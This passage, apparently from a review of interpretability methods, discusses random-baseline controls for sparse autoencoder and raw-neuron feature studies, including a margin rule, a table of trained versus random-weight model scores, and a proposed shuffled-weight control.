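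Stability also has a chance level above zero, because a large dictionary contains many possible matches for each latent. Among 16,384 random directions in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, the closest to any given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with it. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) therefore reports every similarity score against a random dictionary. When training data and compute were limited, reconstruction could look finished while the similarity between runs was still within 1.5 percent of the random value.

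A study also needs to decide how far above a baseline is far enough. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) includes SAEs with frozen random decoders as a standard control and requires a share to exceed the baseline share $q$ by more than

$$m(q) = \min\{0.1,\ (1-q)/2\}$$

If 60 percent of baseline latents pass, more than 70 percent of trained latents must pass, and if 90 percent of baseline latents pass, more than 95 percent of trained latents must. The required margin is smaller at high pass rates because there is little room for improvement. Under this rule, pass rates of 90 percent for trained latents and 87 percent for a baseline would not differ enough, no matter how many latents the researchers sampled.

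The controls above mostly concern SAEs, but *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) applies a control to the raw dimensions of transformers. It runs the same search for features on trained models and on models with random weights. A candidate feature counts as found if its area under the ROC curve is at least 0.75.

| Model | Trained score | Random score | Found in the random model |
|---|---|---|---|
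| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The random models still scored above 0.5, which the paper attributes to similarities between token embeddings that remain after random projection. A separate search without target concepts produced only one candidate across the three random models, which responded to an incoherent set of tokens including "widely", "itched" and "EqualTo".

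This is good evidence that training makes some raw dimensions readable, but the study searched for good features instead of drawing dimensions at random. The same control would suit a random sample of channels from a weight-sparse transformer. Researchers could shuffle the nonzero weights among their existing positions, which would keep the model just as sparse, and have raters judge channels from the original and shuffled models on the same Python code. If raters also found the shuffled channels "somewhat interpretable", the repetitive code would explain that rating better than anything the model had learned.
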